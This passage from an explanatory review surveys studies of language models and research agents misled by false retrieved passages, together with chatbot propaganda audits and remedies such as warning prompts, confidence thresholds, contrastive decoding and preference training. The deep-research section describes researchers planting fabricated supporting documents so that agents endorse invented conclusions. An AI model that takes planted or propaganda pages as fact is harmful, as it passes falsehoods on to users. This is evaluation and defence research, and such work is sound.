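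Larger models often had lower no-degradation rates than smaller ones. Cao and colleagues explain that a model with more right answers has more to lose, which is also the reasoning behind the break-even formula. Irrelevant passages, or true ones about something else, can therefore make a knowledgeable model lose answers it would have gotten right without them, even if the collection isn't full of falsehoods.

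Some of these losses may be scoring errors. A language model marked the answers, and on a sample of 2,000 it disagreed with a second model 7% of the time, which is half the size of Mistral-Large's loss. A marking error on the answer given with the passages, or on the one given without them, can make it look as if the passages changed the result.

*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) varied how many of the three passages in each prompt were false. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. The prompt told the models to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted. The table shows the percentage of known answers that each model lost.

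| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8 | 41.7 |
| 1 | 41.9 | 47.9 |
| 2 | 45.9 | 58.3 |
| 3 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The most surprising result is in the first row, where both models lost around two-fifths of the answers they had known, even with no false passages. Yigit-Sert found these "clean" passages by searching Wikipedia for the question together with its right answer, but didn't check by hand that they contained that answer. Many of them were probably true but unhelpful.

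GPT-4o answered 74 of the 100 questions correctly without passages, but no longer answered 28 of those correctly when given the clean passages. Even if it had corrected all 26 of its earlier mistakes, it would have reached only 72, so search made it less accurate with no false passages present. Replacing one clean passage with a false one made it miss only three more of the 74.

This is a small test, with one person judging the answers, but it shows a weakness in the break-even calculation. The Duke researchers had checked that every true passage supported the right answer, so accuracy with true passages was high. If a system retrieves passages that are true but irrelevant, that accuracy can fall below closed-book accuracy. The formula then gives a negative break-even share, and removing false documents would not be enough to make search worthwhile.

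### Agents that write research reports

A deep research agent splits a broad question into parts, runs many searches, keeps notes and writes a long report. It has more chances than a simple RAG system to come across a false claim, but also more chances to check that claim against other sources.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested two open-source agent programs, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models. They also tested Google's proprietary Gemini Deep Research. For each of 100 research tasks, they had a language model invent a false conclusion and write documents supporting it, then made those documents available to the agent alongside ordinary web results.

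One task asks how to simulate an electric field acting on a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is unknown. The false documents claim that a 2024 release of the chemistry program Gaussian added a keyword that solves the problem, and that 92% of research groups in the field now use it. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed such a conclusion, not if it mentioned or rejected it. A language model scored the reports and agreed with human reviewers 99.7% of the time on a sample of 300.

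No report endorsed a false conclusion without the false documents. With one false document, an average of 54.7% of reports did across the six open-source combinations. That average changed little with three documents (61.0%) or five (58.3%). Gemini Deep Research endorsed the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one false document and 54% with three.

The increase from 0% looks more dramatic than it is because the false conclusions were so specific that no agent was likely to reach one by itself. The result also isn't over-reliance in the strict sense, because Zhu and colleagues didn't establish that the models had learned the right answers in training. For example, a model is unlikely to have learned that a particular keyword in a chemistry program doesn't exist.

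The comparison with Gemini is also uneven. The researchers couldn't change what Google's search returned, so they supplied the documents through the product's option for local sources. Someone who adds a file to a research request usually wants the agent to use it, so it is more reasonable for the agent to follow it.

Even so, the models could have caught the errors. Zhu and colleagues kept a false document only if five models with search tools all classified it as misleading, and the agents ran on three of those models. A model could recognise a document as false when checking it was the whole task, yet endorse its conclusion while writing a report. Similarly, models in *MisleadQA* sometimes recognised that a passage didn't apply and still answered from it.

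A false conclusion reaches the report only if the agent finds a document that states it and accepts it. With three false documents available, the open-source agents retrieved at least one in 72% to 98% of the tasks, and they endorsed the false conclusion in 51% to 81% of those tasks. With Intern-S1-Pro as the model, WebThinker endorsed false conclusions in 55% of its reports and DeerFlow in 76%. Most of the gap arose because WebThinker's searches found the false documents less often, not because it judged them better.

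The apparent source also affected how often the agents endorsed a document's conclusion. The researchers varied the publisher's name and web address, and instructed the model writing the documents to keep their quality the same. The open-source agents endorsed 61.0% of conclusions from prestigious-sounding institutions and 46.2% of those from obscure ones. For Gemini, the figures were 54% and 8%. Format had a larger effect than source on the open-source agents, which endorsed 61.0% of conclusions from documents laid out as research papers and 37.5% of those from social media posts.

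### Why did late documents do the most damage?

Zhu and colleagues also varied when the false documents arrived, using up to three per run. The table shows the percentage of reports that endorsed the false conclusion, averaged over the three models.

| When the documents arrived | DeerFlow | WebThinker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first search | 53.3 | 27.7 | 40.5 |
| During later searches | 49.7 | 38.7 | 44.2 |
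| After the last search, just before the write-up | 83.3 | 87.7 | 85.5 |

The most likely explanation is that later work can displace early evidence. An agent that reads a false document at the start may later find better sources, or drop the claim when it condenses its notes. It can do neither if the document arrives just before the write-up. WebThinker condenses what it reads more heavily than DeerFlow does, which may explain why it did better than DeerFlow with early documents but not with late ones.

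Part of the gap comes from the design of the experiment. In the middle condition, an agent saw a false document only if it matched one of the later searches, whereas the researchers always added the late documents to the final list of results. This difference in exposure can't explain all of the gap, because agents in the main test that had retrieved a false document endorsed its conclusion about 67% of the time on average, still well below 85.5%.

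This result is compatible with *MisleadQA*, in which a false passage did much more harm when it came before the true one. *MisleadQA* tested the order of passages within one prompt, where the model receives all the text together. The agent result concerns when the agent reads each text, and an agent may keep only a line in its notes from something it read an hour ago. When Zhu and colleagues changed only the position of the false documents within a list of search results, the rate was 66.2% with them at the top and 64.5% with them at the bottom.

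Position may have mattered so little because the false documents, unlike those in *MisleadQA*, didn't compete with documents that directly contradicted them. Ordinary web pages about catalysts wouldn't mention an invented keyword, so they wouldn't deny that it exists.

*MisleadQA* left open whether models favour the first passage or the one nearest the question, because the first passage was also the nearest. Most of the models Cao and colleagues tested did slightly better when the best search result came last, next to the question. Both results fit a preference for text near the question, although two of Cao and colleagues' models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, did better with the best result first.

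### What did audits of public chatbots find?

The studies above used questions, documents or agents that researchers had set up for testing, whereas NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, audits the chatbots that people use. According to the technology news site The Decoder, NewsGuard found in August 2025 that the ten largest chatbots repeated false claims about current news in 35% of cases, about twice the rate of a year earlier. The rates ranged from 10% for Claude to 56.67% for Inflection's chatbot, with Gemini at 16.67% and ChatGPT at 40%.

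One question was whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". The story came from a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, and six of the ten chatbots repeated it as fact.

NewsGuard blamed web search for much of the increase in false answers. In August 2024, the chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time. A year later, with search widely available, they always answered. If the earlier rate of false answers was half of 35%, then the share of false answers among the questions they did answer rose from about 25% to 35%, which is less than a doubling. If all the remaining answers corrected the false claim, the share of corrections across all questions also rose, from about 51% to 65%. Search seems to have replaced many refusals with correct answers and many with false ones.

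A year later, the results looked better. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026. Some questions assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and every chatbot pointed out the false premise.

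On average, the chatbots corrected the false stories about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries that appear above ordinary search results did worse but still corrected most of them overall. Google's AI Overviews corrected most of the stories, Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to correct most, and DuckDuckGo's came in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half the questions, so its result rests on fewer than 15 answers.

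NPR also compared these products with ordinary search links, which is useful because people who don't ask a chatbot will usually use a search engine, which is also imperfect. It counted a search as a failure if the relevant links on the first page offered only false information, and an AI answer as a failure if it didn't challenge the false story in any way. The chatbots failed less often than the links, but the summaries failed more often.

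Google disagreed with the method. Its spokesperson told NPR that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. The objection about rarity is partly fair, because the test measures how the products handle propaganda, not how often an ordinary user will receive a false answer. But a rare question can still matter to the person who asks it, and someone who has just seen a false story is likely to ask this kind. The point about context and links is weaker, because a reader who trusts the summary may never open the links.

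The improvement from 2025 to 2026 is uncertain because the two audits used different questions and NPR's figures cover a different set of products. With only 30 questions, the margin of error for a single chatbot that gets three-quarters right is about 15 percentage points either way.

In the same month, however, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that several models gave misinformation when it asked them about fake content and false claims circulating online. They did so both before and after Full Fact had published articles about those claims, so having a correction online did not always prevent the errors.

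### Why can't these audits isolate over-reliance?

To detect over-reliance, a tester needs to know what text the model received and how it would have answered without it. An audit of a public product usually shows neither.

The first gap is especially large for news. A model whose training ended before the attack on the monastery can't know who was responsible, so it has no right answer to abandon if it blames Ukraine. It may have received only false pages, which is a failure of search, or it may have received both true and false pages and chosen badly, which is a failure of judgment. A reader can't tell which happened from the final answer.

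A chatbot's citations are only a little help in judging whether it relied on unreliable text. NPR found that, in most cases, AI answers linked to state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search results did. But citations may not show everything the model read, and an answer can cite a propaganda site in order to reject it. When NPR asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and not from verified data. Judging answers by how often they link to unreliable sites would wrongly count this careful answer as a bad one.

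The user's question can also introduce a false claim. "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" assumes that Ukraine bombed it, so a model that repeats the claim may be following the question rather than a web page.

The products also change after they are tested. Microsoft's search engine stopped showing summaries for the failed questions that NPR had shared with the company, and Google said it had already updated some of its responses. Those changes may help users, but a later test with the same questions would measure the repairs rather than the model's general behaviour.

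An audit could separate the causes if the tester had more control over the product. The tester would ask each question with search off, then again with search on, saving every page the model received. For questions the model answered correctly without search but incorrectly with it, the tester would replace the false pages with true ones and ask again. If the model then answered correctly, the false pages were probably responsible for the error. Most of this is possible with an open-weight model and a search program that the tester runs. With a commercial chatbot, the company would have to let the tester see and replace the pages.

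## What makes models weigh context better?

A better prompt can prevent many of the errors that false passages cause, at least in capable models. In the Duke study, the best prompt for GPT-4o raised its situated faithfulness from 53.9 with a plain prompt to 78.1, about three-quarters of the way to the highest possible score. The best prompt for GPT-4o mini covered about two-thirds of that distance, and the best for Llama-3-8B about a fifth. Llama-3-8B did better when a fixed rule chose its answer, and better still after the researchers retrained it.

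Most of these remedies also make models less accurate when the retrieved passages are true. The situated faithfulness score understates this loss because it weights true and false passages equally, while few real collections contain as many false passages as true ones.

### Warnings and step-by-step comparison

Huang and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt in which the model judges how far to trust the document, a method they call self-guided confidence reasoning. The implicit version is the revised prompt described earlier, which adds a warning about the document and puts the question first. The model gives only its answer.

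The explicit version takes three requests. The model first answers the question with no document, then from the document alone. The third request contains both answers and the document, with instructions to explain how the model reached its first answer and how sure it is, check the document against the facts behind that answer, and then choose between the two answers.

The table gives averages over the six Duke datasets, in percent.

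| Model and prompt | True contexts | False contexts | Situated faithfulness | Better than the plain prompt if the share of false documents exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, plain | 93.3 | 10.1 | 51.7 | |
| GPT-4o mini, implicit | 91.6 | 46.2 | 68.9 | 4% |
| GPT-4o mini, explicit | 87.1 | 51.9 | 69.5 | 13% |
| Llama-3-8B, plain | 91.8 | 10.2 | 51.0 | |
| Llama-3-8B, implicit | 86.4 | 25.0 | 55.7 | 27% |
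| Llama-3-8B, explicit | 79.5 | 27.5 | 53.5 | 42% |

The last column is calculated from the published scores. If a new prompt loses L points with true documents and gains G points with false ones, it improves overall accuracy when the share of false documents exceeds L ÷ (L + G). For GPT-4o mini, the implicit prompt loses 1.7 points and gains 36.1, so it helps even if only one document in 20 is false.

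With GPT-4o mini, the explicit prompt has higher situated faithfulness than the implicit prompt, which is a single warning, but it is more accurate only if more than about 44% of the documents are false. For most collections, the implicit prompt would therefore be more accurate and cheaper. The explicit prompt's advantage is that a person can read the model's reasons.

Both prompts helped Llama-3-8B much less. On the question about Richard Daley's 21 years as mayor, the model correctly listed the Daley family's years in office in Chicago. It then stated that it had no information about Daley as mayor of any other city, but accepted the false document's claim that he was mayor of Philadelphia. The researchers blame weak reasoning, because the model had the necessary facts but failed to infer that they ruled out the document's answer.

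Another approach is to have the model delete untrue sentences from the document and answer from what remains. This did slightly better than the plain prompt with GPT-4o (55.1) but worse with GPT-4o mini (49.4) and Llama-3-8B (46.4).

### When asking for a check does harm

Asking a model to verify a passage can increase errors if the same prompt also tells it to rely on the passage. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested this on 1,827 questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024, all before the reported end of the models' training data. Another model wrote a true and a false passage for each question.

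The original prompt already warned that the passage might be incorrect and instructed the model to give the answer it believed if the passage contradicted its knowledge. A second prompt, Verify, instructed the model to first check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but to use it as "the primary basis for your decision". The table gives the percentage of responses.

| Model | Weights | False answer, false passage: original prompt | False answer, false passage: Verify | Right answer, true passage: original prompt | Right answer, true passage: Verify |
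|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Proprietary | 33.9 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | Proprietary | 42.7 | 74.8 | 92.3 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Proprietary | 82.1 | 91.6 | 84.2 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 79.9 | 86.8 | 77.4 | 55.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 80.8 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 65.0 |

Verify was worse for every model with both kinds of passage. With true passages, nearly all the right answers that GPT-5.1 and o4-mini lost became refusals. Many lost answers also became refusals under the stricter prompt in *MisleadQA*.

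The check requires evidence to be relevant, sufficient and consistent, and a well-written false passage meets all three conditions. But the instruction about which source to prefer seems to have caused most of the harm. On 902 questions about later events, Lai and Huang also tested a prompt that told models to prefer the passage without checking it. In all five models, this prompt produced more false answers than either the original prompt or Verify. The prompts also differ in other wording, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the instruction's effect.

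A third prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and said that the model's own knowledge takes precedence. On the earlier events, it led to fewer false answers than the original prompt in all five models and changed accuracy with true passages by less than a point. Verify had turned 552 of GPT-5.1's right answers into the false passage's answer, and this prompt restored 546 of them, along with 611 of 707 for o4-mini.

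GPT-5.1 answered only 78% of these questions correctly without a passage but about 92% with a true one, which shows that it still used passages to fill gaps in its knowledge. However, the test makes this prompt look better than real use would, because its questions are about past events, whose answers don't change. A user might ask about something that has changed since training, and a prompt that favours the model's knowledge could then lead it to keep an outdated answer.

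It also can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. On the 902 later questions, which o4-mini could rarely answer unaided, it still gave the false answer 75.2% of the time, compared with 82.3% under the original prompt. Its accuracy with true passages fell by 2.5 points.

GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini, both from OpenAI, could answer about the same share of the earlier questions without a passage (60% and 62%). With the original prompt, however, GPT-4.1 mini followed false passages more than twice as often as o4-mini, and about as often as the open models did. A language model judged all the responses, with no human check, but judging errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap between the two OpenAI models.

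### Letting a rule choose the answer

A developer can use a fixed rule to choose between sources instead of asking the model to weigh the evidence. The model answers once without the document and once from the document alone, and a program then compares some sign of confidence in the two answers. Huang and colleagues call this rule-based confidence reasoning.

The simplest rule keeps the model's internal answer if the model's confidence in it is above a threshold such as 0.5, and otherwise uses the document's answer. The confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. Other rules use the model's confidence in the document's answer, or ask the model whether one of the two sources is right. The table compares the rules' scores for situated faithfulness.

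| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 53.9 | 51.7 | 51.0 |
| Ignore every document | 70.8 | 59.0 | 47.4 |
| Best self-guided prompt | 78.1 | 69.5 | 55.7 |
| Ask whether the internal answer is right | 72.6 | 65.0 | 54.1 |
| Ask whether the document is right | 72.4 | 63.5 | 53.1 |
| Threshold on confidence in the internal answer | 74.3 | 66.9 | 58.7 |
| Threshold on confidence in the document's answer | 62.1 | 53.2 | 50.0 |
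| Compare the two confidences | 73.0 | 58.4 | 53.5 |

The threshold on the internal answer was the best rule for all three models, and for Llama-3-8B it also beat the prompts. One reason is that the model produces its internal answer and its confidence in that answer before receiving the document, so the document can't influence either. When Llama-3-8B had to compare the sources itself, it tended to favour the document. With false documents on TriviaQA, it scored 64.6% under the rule and 34.0% with the explicit prompt.

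Models also estimate the reliability of their own answers better than that of answers taken from a document. Given a randomly chosen right answer and wrong answer, Llama-3-8B was more confident in the right one 67% to 81% of the time when the answers came from its own knowledge, depending on the dataset. When they came from the document, the range was 49% to 58%, where chance would give 50%.

However, the rule lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy with true documents from 91.8% under the plain prompt to 74.1%, while raising its accuracy with false ones from 10.2% to 43.3%. The rule therefore gives higher overall accuracy than the plain prompt only if more than about 35% of the documents are false.

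A different threshold would suit a better collection. Suppose p is the chance that the internal answer is right and q is the chance that the document is right, and that the two are independent. When exactly one of them is right, the internal answer is the better choice if

p × (1 − q) > q × (1 − p), which simplifies to p > q

In the Duke test, half the documents are true (q = 0.5), so a confidence threshold of 0.5 makes sense. If 95% of a collection's documents are true, the model should keep its own answer only when that answer is more than 95% likely to be right. This assumes that nothing else, such as the source or the plausibility of the claim, helps to tell true documents from false ones.

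### Comparing token probabilities

ClashEval proposed the rule in the table's last row, token-probability correction. The rule averages the probabilities of the tokens (words or parts of words) in each answer and picks the answer with the higher average.

Choosing the answer with the higher average probability favors the document, because copied answers usually get a high probability whether or not the document is right. Suppose a model gives its own answer an average probability of 80% and the document's answer 90%. This rule picks the document's answer, even if 80% is unusually high for the model's own answers and 90% is ordinary for copied ones.

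A calibrated version compares percentiles instead. If the 80% exceeds the figures for 70% of the model's internal answers, and the 90% exceeds those for only 40% of its copied answers, this version chooses the internal answer. This raised Llama-3-8B's score from 53.5 to 56.0 and GPT-4o mini's from 58.4 to 61.1, but lowered GPT-4o's from 73.0 to 67.3. GPT-4o is right so often on some datasets that even a low-percentile internal answer deserves more trust than a document with an even chance of being false.

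### Why isn't good calibration enough?

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. However, even a perfectly calibrated model can produce confidence scores that are useless to a confidence rule.

A rule that uses a confidence threshold to choose between a model's own answer and a retrieved document needs the model's right answers to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that answers half of all questions correctly and reports 50% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold will either keep all its answers or discard them all in favor of the documents. If half the documents are false, accuracy will be 50% either way.

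Huang and colleagues found that better calibration didn't always improve situated faithfulness. Adjusting Llama-3-8B's confidence on TriviaQA cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 13.6 to 6.8 points. Its situated faithfulness there fell from 73.8 to 71.7, although the same adjustment raised its average over all six datasets from 58.7 to 60.8. Tuning the threshold for each dataset instead gave almost the same average, 60.6. Both methods need example questions with known answers, and the best threshold varied between datasets.

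Training the model to judge its own answers was no more reliable. After training, Llama-3-8B judged its answers more accurately on TriviaQA, but on RedditQA it recognised only 13% of its right answers as right, down from 85%. Under the rule, it then answered most of those questions from the document, and its accuracy when the posts were false fell from 66.5% to 13.1%.

### Does a misled model show any doubt?

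A system could also measure how uncertain the model is about its answer and flag uncertain answers for a person to check. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) found in *Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts* that this misses many of the errors caused by misleading context, because such context often makes a model confident in a wrong answer.

A longer paper by the same three researchers, *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025), describes the experiment. They took 3,000 questions from two datasets and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the supporting passages to include plausible errors. Three open models then answered each question 15 times with no passage, 15 with the true one and 15 with the false one. On questions that a model usually got right without a passage and usually got wrong with the false one, its uncertainty, calculated from the scores it gave to possible next tokens,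 stayed low after its answers had changed.

In one example, Qwen2.5-7B named Joe Biden as the American president when it had no context. After reading a sentence claiming that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it gave that invented name with a higher confidence score than its first answer. Low uncertainty may therefore mean only that the passage was clear. The same weakness limits the Duke rules based on the document's answer, and it makes confidence more useful when a system measures it before adding the passage.

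The three researchers trained small classifiers on the internal states of an open model, focusing on the tokens about which the model was most uncertain. They report that the classifiers predicted wrong answers better than the uncertainty scores did.

### Combining the scores token by token

Contrastive decoding changes how a model picks each token. The system runs the model twice, with and without the context, and combines the two sets of scores before choosing. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, show that several existing methods fit one formula:

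combined score = (1 − τ) × score without context + τ × score with context

Each score is the logarithm of a token's probability, and τ (tau) sets how much the context counts. At τ = 0, the model ignores the context. At τ = 1, it behaves as usual, because its ordinary scores already reflect both the context and what it learned in training. Above 1, the formula subtracts part of the score computed without context, which pushes the answer further towards the context.

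Suppose a model must choose between Canberra and Sydney as Australia's capital. Without context it gives Canberra 80% and Sydney 20%, and a false passage changes this to 30% and 70%. At τ = 0.5, Canberra's combined lead is

0.5 × ln(80 ÷ 20) + 0.5 × ln(30 ÷ 70) ≈ 0.69 − 0.42 = 0.27

which corresponds to a probability of about 57%. The table repeats this for other settings. It also covers the opposite case, in which the model wrongly gives Sydney 80% without context and a true passage raises Canberra from 20% to 70%.

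| τ | Canberra, right memory and false passage | Canberra, wrong memory and true passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 43% |
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 2 | 4% | 96% |

No setting of τ gives Canberra more than half the probability in both columns. A low τ prevents the false passage from misleading the model but also prevents the true one from correcting it, while a high τ allows both. A fixed τ could handle both cases only if the model were more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones, or if true passages influenced it more than false ones did.

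Most earlier methods use a τ above 1, because their designers wanted models to follow the context more closely. Jiang and colleagues built a test, TriState-Bench, to measure what this does in both directions. They asked each model about 6,471 facts in three different wordings and sorted the facts by whether the model got all three right or all three wrong. They then made up three sets of 400 questions for each model:

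- **Correction.** The model's own answer is wrong and the context is right.
- **Resistance.** The model's own answer is right and the context is wrong.
- **Agreement.** Both are right.

As τ increased from 0 to 0.75, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 2% to 71% on the correction questions but fell from 92% to 18% on the resistance questions.

### Changing the setting as the model writes

Jiang and colleagues propose choosing τ separately for each token, a method they call Adaptive Regime Routing. If the most likely token has a higher probability with the context than without it, the method sets τ above 1, and otherwise at or below 1. The more the two sets of probabilities differ, the further τ moves from 1, to a minimum of 0 or a maximum of 2.

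In the Canberra example, the top answer has a probability of 80% without the false passage and 70% with it, so the method moves towards memory. The difference between the two sets of probabilities gives a τ of about 0.81. This raises Canberra's probability from 30% to only about 40%, so the model still answers "Sydney".

The results with real models show the same limit. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly match the correct one, for ordinary decoding (τ = 1) and the new method.

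| Model | Correction: ordinary | Correction: adaptive | Resistance: ordinary | Resistance: adaptive | Agreement: ordinary | Agreement: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 59.5 | 75.0 | 4.5 | 33.3 | 64.8 | 76.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.3 | 88.0 | 5.3 | 22.5 | 82.8 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5 | 85.8 | 1.0 | 15.8 | 86.0 | 88.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 86.5 | 84.3 | 1.8 | 17.0 | 93.8 | 93.8 |

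Every model resisted false context much better than before, but still lost at least two-thirds of the answers it had known. According to the paper's abstract, this doesn't sacrifice correction, but three of the four models scored 2 to 4 points lower on correction.

The method can also lower accuracy when the context is reliable. On four ordinary datasets with reliable passages or tables, it beat ordinary decoding in 8 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 60.4% to 48.4%. The method compares how concentrated the two sets of probabilities are, which only indirectly indicates which source is right.

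Fixed values of τ above 1 did worse than ordinary decoding on all three sets. At τ = 2, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on correction fell from 59.5% to 21.8%, although the context there was always right. This was partly because a high τ also distorts the length of answers. Llama-3-8B gave the right name but then copied whole sentences from the context, while Qwen2.5-7B stopped early and shortened "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander", so neither answer counted as an exact match.

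### Training a model to reason about the conflict

The explicit prompt didn't work well for Llama-3-8B, so Huang and colleagues trained the model to do that kind of reasoning better. Their method, CR-DPO, builds on direct preference optimization, which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one.

The model writes both the preferred and the rejected response to each training question. If its internal answer is wrong, the researchers give it a document with the right answer, tell it that the document is correct, and ask it to explain why. Its explanation is the preferred response. To get the rejected response, they tell the model that its own answer is right and the document is wrong, and it explains that instead. If the internal answer is right, they use a false document, and the preferred response explains why the model should keep its answer.

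Training used 17,895 questions from four datasets, with two pairs of explanations for each. Situated faithfulness rose from 53.5 with the explicit prompt alone to 62.4 after training. The model improved with both true documents (from 79.5% to 82.5%) and false ones (from 27.5% to 42.3%), so it had learned to choose better, not simply to distrust documents. The trained model answered that Daley was mayor of Chicago.

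With true documents, CR-DPO was still less accurate than the plain prompt, which scored 91.8%. It would come out ahead overall only if more than about 23% of the documents in a collection were false. On two benchmarks that weren't part of the training, it beat the plain prompt by only 2.7 points (FreshQA) and 0.4 points (ClashEval). Its average gain over the explicit prompt was larger, at 5.9 points, because the explicit prompt had done worse than the plain one on both.

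The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. They compared these variants with a simpler version that used one pair of explanations per question. The averages below come from its scores on the six datasets.

| Version | Average situated faithfulness |
|---|---|
| One pair per question | 61.5 |
| No written reasoning, only answers | 54.1 |
| Preferred explanations only, none rejected | 56.1 |
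| Training questions from TriviaQA only | 57.0 |
| TriviaQA only, with explanations written by GPT-4o | 55.3 |

Written reasoning mattered most. The result in the last row is surprising, since a stronger model's explanations usually make good training material. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's explanations contain facts that Llama-3-8B hasn't learned, so training it to imitate them also trains it to make things up.

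### Training on context that does and doesn't apply

Li and colleagues improved Qwen3-8B with Jurisdiction In-Context Learning (J-ICL), the training method described earlier, which mixes worked examples whose rule applies to the question with examples whose rule doesn't. Many training prompts come in pairs that share a question and a right answer but have examples that follow different rules. In some pairs only one of the rules applies, and in others neither does. The model learns only from the final answer and gets no label showing whether a prompt's rule applies.

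The table gives each score, in percent, before and after this training. ICLEval, a standard test of learning from valid examples, shows whether the model can still follow context when it should.

| Model | ICLEval | Real answers | False-rule answers | Reality Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 67.2 → 73.1 | 20.6 → 22.9 | 53.9 → 60.5 | 27.7 → 27.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.7 → 76.0 | 23.1 → 28.9 | 60.7 → 56.1 | 27.5 → 34.0 |
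| Qwen3-14B | 72.3 → 78.4 | 19.3 → 32.3 | 60.7 → 55.2 | 24.1 → 36.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.3 → 69.3 | 17.7 → 33.4 | 68.5 → 43.7 | 20.5 → 43.3 |

All four models got better at following valid examples, and three also got better at rejecting false rules. Of the remedies here, this one most clearly improved both abilities, although every model still gave the false rule's answer more often than the real rule's. The smallest model gave more answers that matched each rule and fewer that matched neither, so it got better at the tasks but not at choosing between rules.

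Li and colleagues also report that J-ICL's Reality Rate was 18.1 points higher on average than those of Symbol Tuning and MetaICL. That figure overstates the improvement, because the other two methods had lowered the Reality Rate in all four models. Compared with the original models, J-ICL's average gain was 10.4 points.

Leaving out the pairs in which neither rule applies lowered Qwen3-8B's Reality Rate by 7.7 points, compared with 2.8 points for leaving out the pairs that contrast a valid rule with an invalid one. Training on several different bad rules for the same question may keep the model from learning to reject only one kind.

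A model might pass this test by learning that words such as "private" mean it should ignore the examples. To check, the researchers described the same rule as either private or official, and stated both times that it applied to the question. After training, Qwen3-8B gave the same answer under both descriptions in 96.8% of cases, so it wasn't simply reacting to those words. The method remains untested on false retrieved passages, which seldom come with worked examples or a statement of where they apply.

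Another possible approach is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model according to the results of its own attempts. Knowledgeable-R1, which Jeripity Venkata cites, uses it to balance internal knowledge and context. The mix of training passages would matter here too, because if half of them are false, a model rewarded for right answers may learn to trust passages less than it should in a mostly accurate collection.

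### What each remedy needs

Someone who uses a proprietary model through its maker's service can change the prompt and combine several answers, but usually can't change how the model picks its tokens.

| Remedy | What it needs | Possible with text responses alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, with the document after the question | One request | Yes |
| Explicit comparison | Three requests | Yes |
| Asking whether an answer is right | Three requests | Yes |
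| Threshold on the internal answer | Two answers and the first one's token probabilities | Yes, by repeating the question |
| Comparing token probabilities | Probabilities for both answers | No |
| Contrastive decoding | All token probabilities, with and without context, at every step | No |
| CR-DPO or J-ICL | Training questions, computing power and a way to retrain the model | No |

A developer can use the threshold method even when a service hides token probabilities, by asking the same question several times and using the share of matching answers as the confidence. With a tuned threshold, this scored 60.7 on Llama-3-8B, almost the same as token probabilities (60.6). Without tuning, it scored 55.7, and the repeated requests add to the cost.

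Contrastive decoding requires more access to the model. Jiang and colleagues say their method can't run on models such as GPT-4 and Claude. Using steering directions, such as the one Lou and colleagues found, also requires access to a model's internal states. The makers of proprietary models could use any of these methods themselves.

A small team can use CR-DPO to train an open model. The Duke researchers trained Llama-3-8B on four graphics processors and adjusted only a small set of added weights. But they needed thousands of questions with known answers, and the trained model is slower because it has to write out its reasoning each time.

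Methods that compare the two sources as the model answers are also slow, and Mohsin and colleagues warn that these methods still tend to give too much weight to fluent context. The prompts, confidence rules and CR-DPO were all tested with one document at a time. Huang and colleagues describe RobustRAG, a method for systems that retrieve several documents. It gets a separate answer from each document and combines the answers, so that one bad document can't affect how the model interprets the rest.

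A developer could also give the model a credibility score for each source. The Duke researchers doubt that this would be enough, because many online authors are anonymous and a claim may pass through several sites before a search finds it. They advise choosing between the implicit and explicit prompts by testing both on a sample of questions with known answers. The sample should contain about the same proportion of false documents as the real collection, or the test could favour a prompt that makes the finished system less accurate.
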